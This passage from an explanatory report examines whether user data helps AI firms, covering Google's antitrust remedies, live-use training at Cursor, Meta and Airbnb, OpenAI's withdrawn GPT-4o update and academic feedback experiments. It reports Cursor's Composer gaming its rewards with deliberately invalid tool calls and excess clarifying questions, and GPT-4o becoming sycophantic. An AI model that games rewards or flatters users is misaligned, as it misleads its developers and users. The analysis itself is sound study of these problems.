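The order remains in dispute. Google has complained to the trial court that the government and the states want measures that go beyond the order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Both sides have also appealed. The government and the states want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and other companies, as MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported in July.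 In October, Google asked the same court to overturn the verdict. The two sides jointly requested a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

Google is fighting a similar requirement in Europe, where the Digital Markets Act gives competing search engines a right to request its data. It has appealed the European Commission's decision on how it must share search histories, and says the decision does not require "sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*).

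Google has a commercial reason to make this argument, but the privacy problem is real. In 2006 the internet company AOL released search logs without users' names, and reporters identified a 62-year-old woman in Georgia from her searches. Rare queries are more likely to reveal who typed them, and they are also the ones a small search engine most needs. If Google removes rare queries to protect privacy, its competitors will mostly receive data on common queries, which they can already answer well.

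### What carries over to AI models

Google's click data would help an AI chatbot most directly when the chatbot searches the web, because choosing which pages to read is much like ranking search results. Writing an answer is a different problem. A click identifies a page that already exists, so the search engine only has to rank it higher. A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer rules out one of an almost unlimited number of possible answers without supplying a better one, so the firm still has to find a good answer and train the model to produce it.

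Chat records can also include information that clicks don't, such as users' corrections and complaints. The search studies therefore cannot show whether a thousand coding sessions are worth more or less than a thousand searches.

The distinction between common and rare requests probably still matters for language models, but less than for search engines. Search engines already use clicks on similar queries, and Allcott and colleagues got much the same results when they allowed for this. A language model goes much further, and can often answer a question that no customer has asked before, because it has learned about the subject from books, websites and code. A new AI firm can get this general knowledge without any users, so it may handle unusual requests much better than Cliqz did.

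Google's original algorithm ranked pages by the links between them, which it could do without data from users. At the time, Yahoo was sorting websites by hand. Klein and colleagues say Google began learning from clicks in 2001, and it led the market by 2003. Its early progress shows that a newcomer can compete with an established firm by using a better source of information, though usage data may have helped Google stay ahead later.

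Rare requests are likely to matter most when no public source covers them, as with questions about a bank's internal software. An AI firm that could train on records of such requests might gain an advantage like Google's in rare queries, but business customers are least willing to share those records.

The finding that users barely respond to better search results may not apply to AI products. Search is free, and most results are good enough that a small improvement gives people little reason to switch. A developer who pays for a coding assistant and sees it fail has a stronger reason to try another model, and some code editors let developers switch models from a menu.

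## What firms report from training on live use

Cursor, Meta and Airbnb have published results from training AI products while people use them, and OpenAI has explained an update that it had to withdraw. Many of the results come from A/B tests, in which a firm randomly gives some users a new version of a model and others the current one, then compares how the two groups behave. A well-run A/B test can show that the new version changed users' behaviour, but not how much of the change came from user data if the firm improved other things at the same time.

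### How Cursor Tab learns when to make a suggestion

Cursor Tab predicts a developer's next edit and suggests it, and the developer can press Tab to accept. The model runs whenever a developer types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so it is best to show nothing when even a perfect model could not know what the developer will do next.

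A firm can hold back bad suggestions by adding a filter. GitHub Copilot used one in 2022, as Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. The filter calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the developer had accepted the last suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to avoid bad suggestions, so it trained the model with reinforcement learning.

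Suppose Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the developer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can set a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25%. If developers accept 40 out of 100 suggestions of some kind, the total reward is 40 × 0.75 − 60 × 0.25 = 15, so the model learns to keep making them. If they accept only 10, the total is −15, and the model does better by showing nothing. Cursor could set any other threshold t with rewards of 1 − t and −t. Its real reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's length.

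Cursor uses a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the model's weights directly towards higher rewards without a separate estimate of p. A "policy" is a rule for choosing what to do, and here the policy is the Tab model. Its choices are partly random, so it tries different things in similar situations. For each choice, the training software works out which change to the weights would make that choice more likely, and multiplies the change by the reward. It then averages the results over many choices to get the update:

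average of R(s, a) · ∇log π(a | s).

Here s is the state of the developer's code, a is what the model shows, and R is the reward. π(a | s) is the probability that the model shows a when the code is in state s, and ∇ is the change in weights that raises that probability fastest. A negative reward reverses the change, which makes the model less likely to show a in that state again.

### Why the data has to come from the current model

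The formula works only if the choices in the average come from the same model the firm is updating. After an update, the model makes different suggestions, so earlier records include some mistakes it no longer makes and omit any new ones.

Training software can partly correct for this by giving extra weight to old records of choices that the new model makes more often. But if the old model made a suggestion in 1% of cases and the new one makes it in 20%, each old record of that suggestion counts 20 times, so a few unusual developers can distort the result.

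Researchers call data from the current model "on-policy". To get it, Cursor has to give each new version of Tab to its users and see how they respond. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, Tab handles about 33 million in two hours. A rival with a hundredth of the traffic would need more than eight days to collect that many requests.

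The rival might manage with far fewer, since Jackson and colleagues do not report how the results depend on the amount of data. But a large user base could plausibly help, because it lets the firm complete more rounds of training in the same time.

The need for fresh data also makes old records less useful for this kind of training, so Cursor could delete each batch after the update. When a developer in Cursor's editor rejects an answer from an OpenAI model, the record is off-policy for any model that Cursor trains, because a different model produced the answer. Cursor could still use the record in other ways, such as training its model to imitate what the developer wrote instead.

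### What Tab gained

The new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and developers accept them at a 28% higher rate. Developers therefore accept about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

The benefit is mainly fewer interruptions, which helps developers concentrate. If they used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79 instead of 100, still accept 30, and reject 49 instead of 70. But a firm can raise its acceptance rate just by hiding the suggestions least likely to be accepted, so the figures do not show that the remaining ones got better. Cursor also did not report how well a filter like Copilot's would have done.

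### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's model for larger jobs, is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Cursor trains it mostly in simulated coding environments, which can reproduce a developer's computer quite accurately but have much more difficulty simulating the developer. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported that Cursor was also training Composer on live sessions, a method it calls real-time RL.

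Each cycle takes about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from developers' sessions with the current version of Composer.
2. It turns the developers' responses into rewards.
3. It uses the rewards to update the model's weights.
4. It tests the new version for signs that it has become worse. The tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers.
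5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Cursor needs large batches because developers' reactions are a noisy signal even when the data is fresh. Older data would also make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor ran A/B tests of Composer 1.5 among developers who let the editor choose a model for them. It reported three results.

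| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages from users | −3.13% |
| Latency (how long users wait) | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues give no starting values, margins of error or number of users. If these are relative changes and developers used to keep 80% of edits, they would now keep about 82%. The number of cycles behind the gains is also unclear, and an increase of 2.28% would be fast progress for one day of training but slow for three months.

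### How Composer gamed its rewards

Composer learned at least two ways to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. It reads files and runs commands by issuing instructions called tool calls, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. A discarded example could not earn a negative reward, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose success scores +1 and failure −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of completing a task. A real attempt scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a broken call scores 0, which is better. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

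The other trick Composer learned was to put off risky edits by asking the developer to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Clarifying questions are often useful, but this reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking them, and the share of responses that contained edits started to fall. Cursor noticed the fall while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

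Tab also gets a reward of zero when it suggests nothing. This works well because developers have not asked Tab for a suggestion and often do not need one, whereas a developer who asks Composer to fix a bug wants an edit.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while one that cheats on real work annoys the developer who needs it done. This only applies to failures that developers notice. If Composer writes code with a hidden security flaw, the edit may stay in place for years and count as a success.

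### How much of Composer's progress came from live training

Cursor relies on live training for only part of Composer's improvement. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, called live training "pretty inefficient" in the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Some of the company's processors sit idle while it waits for users' responses. In a simulation, a model can attempt the same task 16 or even 128 times, so the software can compare good attempts with bad ones. In live use, a developer normally gives feedback on only one attempt.

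Live training also requires a model that is already good, because people will not use a bad one long enough to give feedback. Cassano said that for this reason Cursor could not use live training to build a model from scratch. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which supplied some of the computing infrastructure, called live training the "cherry on top".

Cursor attributes a large benchmark gain in Composer 2 to methods other than real-time RL. The model's starting point, the open-weight Kimi K2.5, scored 36.0 on CursorBench, and Composer 1.5 scored 44.2. Composer 2 scored 61.3 after further training on code and large-scale RL in simulated environments, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). These scores are not directly comparable with the share of edits that developers keep.

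Customer data may have contributed to those methods too. Cursor chose simulated tasks that reflect the most common uses of its product. A firm without users would have to identify common uses some other way. Cassano agreed when the interviewer suggested that Cursor's position gave it unusual access to data for its further training on code.

Since then, Cursor has used its records on a much larger scale. In July 2026 it announced Grok 4.5, trained jointly with SpaceX's AI division, its future owner. Cursor says the training included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", covering developers' interactions with AI agents as well as existing software. SpaceX also contributed a great deal of computing power, so the model's scores cannot show how much the data helped.

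The five-hour cycle may also get harder to maintain. In March, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. As agents take on longer jobs, users may check on them only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to be less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a complete result. Cassano expects the training cycle to lengthen again.

### Meta's chat characters

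Meta has published more complete results than Cursor, for the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of that model. Meta developed the first seven before the public launch in July 2024, using internal testing and a few small trials. It released the other eight to the public between August 2024 and the spring of 2025.

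For each new version, Meta samples recent conversations, removes private or unsafe material and discards near-duplicates. It also adjusts the mix so that, for example, no character accounts for more than 3% of the conversations. Trained annotators compare possible replies, choose the more engaging one and rewrite poor ones.

Meta uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score r. The model predicts that an annotator will prefer reply A to reply B with probability

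1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If reply A scores one point higher than reply B, the estimated chance that A is the preferred reply is about 73%. Meta built the chat model from its own open-weight model, Llama 3.1. The chat model first learns to imitate the highest-scoring of several candidate replies, then goes through reinforcement learning with the reward model's scores as its main reward.

In this system, users mostly supply the conversations and annotators judge the replies. Meta also trained models to predict users' own reactions, such as whether they would give a thumbs-up or write back within ten minutes. It used some of these predictions to choose replies for the chat model to imitate, but found them unsuitable as a direct reward.

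One reason was that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the character was thanking them or wishing them good night. A model that learned from these ratings would become more flattering. Users also tended to reward the final answer and leave early clarifying questions unrated, so the model would learn to ask too few questions. Composer's reward had led it to ask too many.

### Eight A/B tests at Meta

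Meta tested each public version for a week, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. It measured "engagement breadth", roughly the average share of days on which a person used the product. It also measured "engagement depth", the average amount of use, such as messages sent, among people who used it at all. The table shows the changes, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. The last column shows how often Meta's reward model scored the new version's replies higher than its predecessor's in users' conversations.

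| Version | Change in breadth, % | Change in depth, % | Reward model preferred it, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.38 (−1.70 to 0.95) | 3.5 (−0.8 to 8.0) | 52.2 |
| 9 | 1.73 (0.71 to 2.76) | 1.4 (−3.0 to 6.0) | 53.6 |
| 10 | 2.09 (0.94 to 3.25) | 3.8 (0.4 to 7.3) | 63.7 |
| 11 | 4.47 (3.47 to 5.48) | 18.2 (15.8 to 20.7) | 66.5 |
| 12 | 0.05 (−0.40 to 0.48) | −2.9 (−5.6 to −0.2) | 70.7 |
| 13 | 2.12 (1.56 to 2.68) | 19.4 (17.2 to 21.7) | 58.8 |
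| 14 | 8.8 (6.5 to 11.2) | 11.2 (7.4 to 15.2) | 68.1 |
| 15 | 0.41 (−0.12 to 0.94) | 5.0 (4.0 to 6.0) | 55.7 |

Nie and colleagues' detailed results show increases on both measures for six of the eight versions, not seven as they say. We can rule out chance on both measures for only four of the six (versions 10, 11, 13 and 14). The gains are still impressive, especially in depth.

Version 12 failed because training had fitted its replies to the reward model more than to what users liked. The reward model rated its replies better 70.7% of the time in users' conversations, but only 43.7% of the time in conversations from Meta's internal testing. Meta concluded that it should keep the figure for users' conversations below 65%, and ideally near 60%. This limit is not very reliable, since versions 11 and 14 exceeded it and were among the most successful. The gap between the two figures may be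 a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12 and 11 points for version 14.

### How much of Meta's gain came from user data

Meta made other improvements at the same time. Version 9 let characters create pictures on request, which Meta found raised breadth by 1.7%, about as much as the whole version did. Version 10 let characters offer pictures without being asked, and Nie and colleagues call this the main reason for that version's gain. In another test, changing the RL algorithm raised breadth by 1.5%.

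Characters also became better at following their creators' instructions. The share of replies that broke them fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. But it had already fallen to 7.5% in version 7, before the public launch, so most of the improvement came from testers and annotators, without the public's conversations.

Meta's clearest evidence for the value of user data comes from an experiment on freshness. The researchers used RL to train two copies of the same model, one with prompts from users' conversations with the latest version and the other with prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The copy trained with recent prompts had 1.6% more breadth and 10.6% more depth, a large effect from changing only the data. The experiment shows that recent conversations are better for training than old ones, but not how many conversations a firm needs.

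The annotators' choices went out of date quickly too. A reward model that Meta trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of choices in the September batch, but only 57.5% in the December batch. Guessing would get 50%. After Meta added the later data, accuracy on the December batch rose to 74.2%. A rival with a copy of the old choices would therefore still need new ones.

### Customer support at Airbnb

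Airbnb used feedback from support staff to train a system that helps them answer customers. The system searches about ten thousand documents, such as policies and past cases, and drafts two replies. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a US-based pilot in which 40 support staff chose the better draft and recorded whether they used it and why. They also rated the documents and named any that the system had missed. The researchers collected this feedback from more than 5,000 cases.

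Airbnb had previously labelled past cases separately from customer service, and took three months to update its models. With labels from live work, it could update them in weeks. The researchers compared the system before training with versions trained on each kind of label. The first two measures in the table concern the documents. Citation accuracy measures how closely the documents a reply cites match those a person would cite.

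| Measure | Before | Separate labels | Live labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents in the top 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top 8 that are relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Citation accuracy | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Live labels improved the two document measures by 11.7% and 14.8%, and helpfulness by 8.4%. Staff also used the system's drafts 4.5% more often. The separate labels produced 40% to 70% of the gain on each measure in the table. The test cases came from the live system, which may have favoured the live labels.

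The quality of the labels may matter more than when staff provided them. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to remove inconsistent labels, including about a third of the examples for the model that writes the replies. Without this step, live labels gave exactly the same document scores and citation accuracy as the separate labels, though they still had a small advantage in helpfulness and correctness.

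The benefit also depended on how good the model already was. With live labels, the helpfulness score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0.373 to 0.636, while that of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rose only from 0.632 to 0.644. The data made the small model about as helpful as the larger one had been without it. If this pattern holds more widely, such feedback becomes less valuable as the models that anyone can download improve.

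Airbnb needed only 40 employees and a few thousand cases, which any company with a moderately large support department could match. But the cases concern Airbnb's policies and customers, so a competitor would have little use for them. The pilot was also short and only in English, and the researchers warn that staff may tire of labelling.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that training on users' ratings can make a product worse. On 24 April 2025, the company began releasing an update to this model, which then powered ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

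The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memories of past chats and added more recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not measure how much each change contributed.

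An example with invented numbers shows how a small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.3 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the totals are 0.8 − 0.5w for the honest reply and 0.6 + 0.3w for the flattering one. The honest reply scores higher when w is below 25%. Above that, training favours flattery, even if the main reward still has most of the weight.

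The results of OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the release, and people in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

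OpenAI later said this was the wrong decision. It added tests for sycophancy and promised to delay future releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even if A/B tests looked good.

### What users reward and what serves them

The A/B test did not catch the problem because it relied on much the same information as the training. If people give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a model that learns from thumbs-ups will flatter them, and a test that counts thumbs-ups will show an improvement. Even ten times as many ratings would have shown OpenAI only how much people liked the answers.

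Meta's measures have the same weakness. Someone might send more messages to an AI character because they enjoy it, or because they are lonely and find it hard to stop, and the engagement results would look the same. Optimising for engagement also appears to have made the model worse at other things. Version 14 scored 55.8% on a standard programming test, compared with 86.0% for the Llama model that Meta started from. The drop may not matter in a chat character, but it would in a general assistant.

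Even feedback from experts can make a model worse in some ways. When Airbnb trained its model on the replies that support staff clearly preferred, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766 but citation accuracy fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When Airbnb kept only the preferred replies that staff had also used with customers, helpfulness was 0.718 and citation accuracy rose to 0.137. Staff may have been more careful about what they sent to customers than about which draft they preferred.

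A data feedback loop can therefore increase use without making the product more useful. A flattering chatbot might attract more conversations and so more ratings, and training on those ratings might make it more flattering. Coding assistants are less prone to this because a program either works or does not, although developers may not find out for some time.

### The missing comparison with other data

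A firm whose live training achieved little has little reason to write about it. Cursor's reports help promote its products, and OpenAI explained its failure only after the update had reached the public. Meta did publish the results of its failed version, which makes its account more credible. The firms also choose their own measures, so we cannot tell whether 2% more kept edits at Cursor is a bigger achievement than 2% more engagement breadth at Meta.

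None of these reports compares user data with other data that would have cost the same. Suppose Cursor spends $5 million on live training and developers keep 2% more edits. If spending the same money on simulated tasks would have produced a 3% gain, a rival without users could do better than Cursor by buying more computing power. If it would have produced only a 1% gain, Cursor's users give the company an advantage that is expensive to match. The published A/B results would be the same in both cases.

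Airbnb's comparison comes closest to showing whether customers' reactions are a better use of a training budget than other data. But its separate labels came partly from its own customers' cases, and the researchers did not report what each set of data cost. A firm could settle the question by training two copies of a model on equal budgets, one with customers' reactions and the other with simulated tasks or paid labels, and then testing both on live users.

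## What controlled experiments show about user data and its substitutes

Researchers have made this comparison on a small scale, using public records of conversations. Most of their experiments separate users' requests from their reactions to the answers, and the two differ in value.

### InstructGPT's customers and contractors

OpenAI took many of the requests it used to train InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, from customers, but paid about 40 contractors to judge the answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Customers had typed the requests into a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, where OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they wrote. The contractors wrote good answers to some requests and ranked the model's attempts at others. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings,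 then used it to train GPT-3 with reinforcement learning on about 31,000 customer prompts. The contractors preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, even when the new model had less than a hundredth as many parameters.

OpenAI learned from its customers' prompts what people wanted from a language model. Public training sets at the time leaned towards tasks with short answers that are easy to check, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. About 78% of the time, the contractors preferred InstructGPT to a version of GPT-3 trained on one of the public sets. InstructGPT was also trained on the contractors' rankings, so the prompts explain only part of this result.

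A firm does not need many customers to collect 31,000 prompts. A chatbot with a billion conversations a day would receive that many in about three seconds, and a start-up with 1,000 conversations a day would take a month. The contractors also wrote prompts themselves, which started the process before any customers had used such a model.

### Training on users' complaints

A firm might hope to use its users' complaints, which are free, in place of paid judges. Most academic tests of this idea use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI's models. Participants got free access to the models in exchange for their conversation logs.

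Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, found that 26.5% of the users' messages in WildChat retried an earlier request with some feedback, such as asking for more detail. Only about 1% expressed satisfaction. The researchers, most of them at Meta, gave this feedback to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and had it rewrite the answer. They then trained the model to prefer the rewrite, y⁺, to the original answer, y⁻. Their method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the weights to increase

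log σ(β·[ln(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − ln(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))]).

Here x is the conversation so far plus a summary of the user's tastes. π is the probability that the model gives a particular answer, π₀ is that probability before training, and β sets how strongly a change in these probabilities counts. As in the reward model for Meta's chat characters, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). If β = 1, doubling the probability of the rewrite and halving that of the original raises σ from 0.5 to 0.8.

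For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the model on new answers written without access to the complaint or the original answer. The first two rows of the table show how each copy's answers compared with ChatGPT's original ones, as judged by an OpenAI model. The last two rows show results on standard tests, which an AI judge also marked.

| Measure | Before training | New answers, complaint unseen | Rewrites using the complaint |
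|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall, % | 32.5 | 46.3 | 52.0 |
| Better suited to the user's tastes, % | 38.2 | 52.5 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, % | 20.9 | 34.7 | 35.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 21.3 | 50.0 | 51.2 |

Training without the complaints produced about 71% of the overall gain and about 96% of the gain on the standard tests. Both copies of the model were trained on users' requests, so users contributed to all the results. But their complaints added only about a point on tests that don't account for the individual user.

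Jin and colleagues also tested a reward model that used each user's earlier conversations. It raised the score for suiting users' tastes to 61.0%, from 52.7% with a reward model that had no information about the user, but made almost no difference on the standard tests. This is better evidence for within-user learning than for across-user learning.

Conversations from 1,268 people also produced a better model than the same amount of data from 10 people. This favours firms with many customers over those with a few heavy users, although a small start-up can find that many people.

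Complaints also need filtering. Without it, the rewrites improved the model's score with users by only 2.5 points, compared with more than 20 after a reward model removed the poor examples.

These experiments may underestimate what a firm could learn from its own product. The complaints in WildChat were about ChatGPT's answers, but Jin and colleagues replaced those answers with Llama's before training, so some complaints will have described faults that Llama's answers did not have. A firm with a live product knows which answer provoked each complaint.

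In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in about 13% of WildChat's 148,715 longer conversations. From these they built 20,281 pairs of better and worse answers and used them to train three small open-weight models, Phi 3, Qwen 2 and Llama 3. They compared the trained models with the originals and with models trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 makes all the judgements. They report that training on users' feedback significantly improved the models' agreement with users' preferences. In one version of the data, GPT-4 also wrote the better answers, so some of the improvement there could have come from copying GPT-4 rather than from the feedback.

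### Complaints that made a model worse

A similar experiment at New York University had less encouraging results. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to users' requests, with or without seeing the user's complaint about the original answer. They trained two older models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 conversations per run. The table shows the results with WildChat data. MT-Bench has 80 short, two-part questions written for testing, while WildBench has longer requests from real users.

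| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Rewrites using the complaints | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Training on the complaints gave the best scores on the short questions but seriously hurt performance on the realistic ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests already state clearly what the person wants. A model trained on complaints learns to guess at unstated wishes, which may make it follow clear instructions less closely.

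Praise can be misleading as well. In both sets of conversations Liu and colleagues studied, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because people thanked the model for answering requests it should have refused.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the tests are at fault. They had two models revise answers that users had complained about, with and without seeing the complaint. Across 1,000 real cases, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed it 53% of the time with the complaint and 26% without it.

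They then had a stronger AI model judge which revision was better in cases where only the one that used the complaint had fixed the problem. It chose the corrected answer only 34% of the time for Gemini's revisions and 54% for Qwen's. AI judges tended to reward better style and overlook errors that the models could not find by themselves.

The measure of success favors the complaint, because a revision counts as a fix if it does what the user asked. The automatic verdicts on real complaints were also unreliable. Their agreement with human checkers was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The evidence is stronger for errors that the researchers planted in correct answers, where agreement was 0.81. Showing the model how to fix these errors raised Gemini's success rate from 86% to 96% and Qwen's from 43% to 78%.

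Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models, so their study does not contradict Liu and colleagues' poor training results. A complaint that helps correct one answer may not help a model answer the next person's question. More than half of the complaints were not relevant to other people. For example, if someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a model can usefully remember that about this person, but it should not learn to give everyone vegan recipes.

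If AI judges miss genuine corrections, a firm that relies on these judges could discard some of its most useful data. Jin and colleagues' filter, for example, rejected any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original. A firm with many users can check such decisions with A/B tests. Its customers may therefore help it find out which training works, even when their conversations are poor training material.

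### Unequal data from Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Developers use its rankings in their marketing. Developers that run their models on their own servers can also learn from the visitors, because they receive every question the site sends to those models.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about 20% of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. The site showed some firms' models more often than others' and let certain firms test unreleased versions privately. Meta tested 27 such versions before it released Llama 4.

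The researchers tested the value of this data by training a small model on three mixtures of the same size, with different shares of Arena data. With none, the model won 23.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of 500 questions from Arena visitors. It won 42.7% when Arena data made up 30% of the mixture, and 49.9% at 70%. Raising the share from zero to 30% therefore added about 19 points, while raising it from 30% to 70% added only about 7. Arena data did not improve the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

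The Arena's operators disputed the figures for open models and said their policy on testing unreleased models was public. They also objected that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge, so the experiment did not show that a model would win more votes from people. That last objection is fair, especially because AI judges often overlook real corrections.

Even so, the experiment suggests that user data mainly helps a model handle the kinds of requests in that data, which is a narrower benefit than general improvement. This can still be commercially valuable, since a coding assistant's customers will probably keep making similar requests.

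### What a simulated user misses

A firm without customers can simulate them with a language model. Cursor considers users much harder to simulate than the computers they use, and an experiment at the University of California, Berkeley supports this for some tasks.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small assistant, each with a different simulated user. AI judges scored the conversations. The most basic simulator was a language model told to act like a person, and the most realistic was the same model after training on real users' messages from WildChat. The researchers then tested each assistant on WildBench, which has a checklist of what a good answer to each request should contain.

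| Simulated user in training | Checklist items met, % |
|---|---|
| None (assistant before training) | 51.1 |
| Model told to act like a user | 53.6 |
| The same, but starting with a real user's first message | 56.6 |
| Model told to act like a user with a given personality | 57.7 |
| Model trained on real users' messages | 61.5 |

In a further test, 283 people worked on writing tasks with two assistants side by side. They preferred the assistant trained with the most realistic simulator to the untrained one 58% of the time. They preferred the assistant trained with the basic simulator to the untrained one only 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

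The role-playing models were too cooperative. They wrote clear, predictable messages, whereas real people leave out information, skip steps, get frustrated and rephrase things in confusing ways. An assistant trained only with polite, organised users is unprepared for this, and its disadvantage grew as conversations got longer. Using a larger model for the role-play did not help significantly unless it was trained on real messages, which suggests that the role-playing models lacked knowledge of how people behave, not general ability.

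The realistic simulator's advantage was largest in creative writing (12.9 percentage points), followed by role play (11.8) and editing (10.2). The difference was not significant in maths and coding. Those tasks usually have a right answer, so the assistant's ability to solve the problem matters more than how it deals with the user.

Every simulator that Suh and colleagues tested drew on data from real users. Even the basic one received goals taken from WildChat conversations. But all of this data was public, so a newcomer could have trained the same simulator without any customers. The data also seems to have stayed useful. It dated from April 2023 to May 2024, and the assistant trained with it still did best when tested with a simulator based on later conversations. In Meta's experiment with chat characters, however, fresh conversations were much better than old ones, possibly because users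 were reacting to characters that kept changing.

### Improvement loops without customers

Agents that operate software are easier to train without users, because a program can often check whether they have finished the job. Several developers have built loops in which an agent practises, its failures determine the next set of tasks, and the agent trains again.

In *Agentic Qwen*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Alibaba used one large model, Qwen3-235B, to play the customer, simulate the software and score an agent's results. The first tasks are simple, such as booking a flight. After each round, the large model adds complications. The flight may be sold out, or a customer may demand cash compensation when their membership level entitles them only to a voucher, in which case the agent has to check that level and refuse the cash.

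After three rounds, an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on tests of using software tools had risen from 23.8 to 47.4, and a 30-billion-parameter model's had risen from 36.2 to 50.2. Qwen3-235B itself scores 52.0. Lyu and colleagues stopped after three rounds because they expected more to add little. Their method probably helped create this limit, since it kept a new task only if a strong model could already solve it. The tests also cannot fully measure what the simulated customers lack, because a language model also plays the customer in some of the tests.

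ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used paid annotators in place of customers. Its *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent that operates computers and phones by looking at the screen. ByteDance installed recording software on the annotators' own computers and asked them to explain their thinking aloud as they worked. Some were experts, and others were novices figuring out unfamiliar programs. The agent also learns from its own attempts. It imitates the successful ones, and the weaker ones go into an earlier stage of training.

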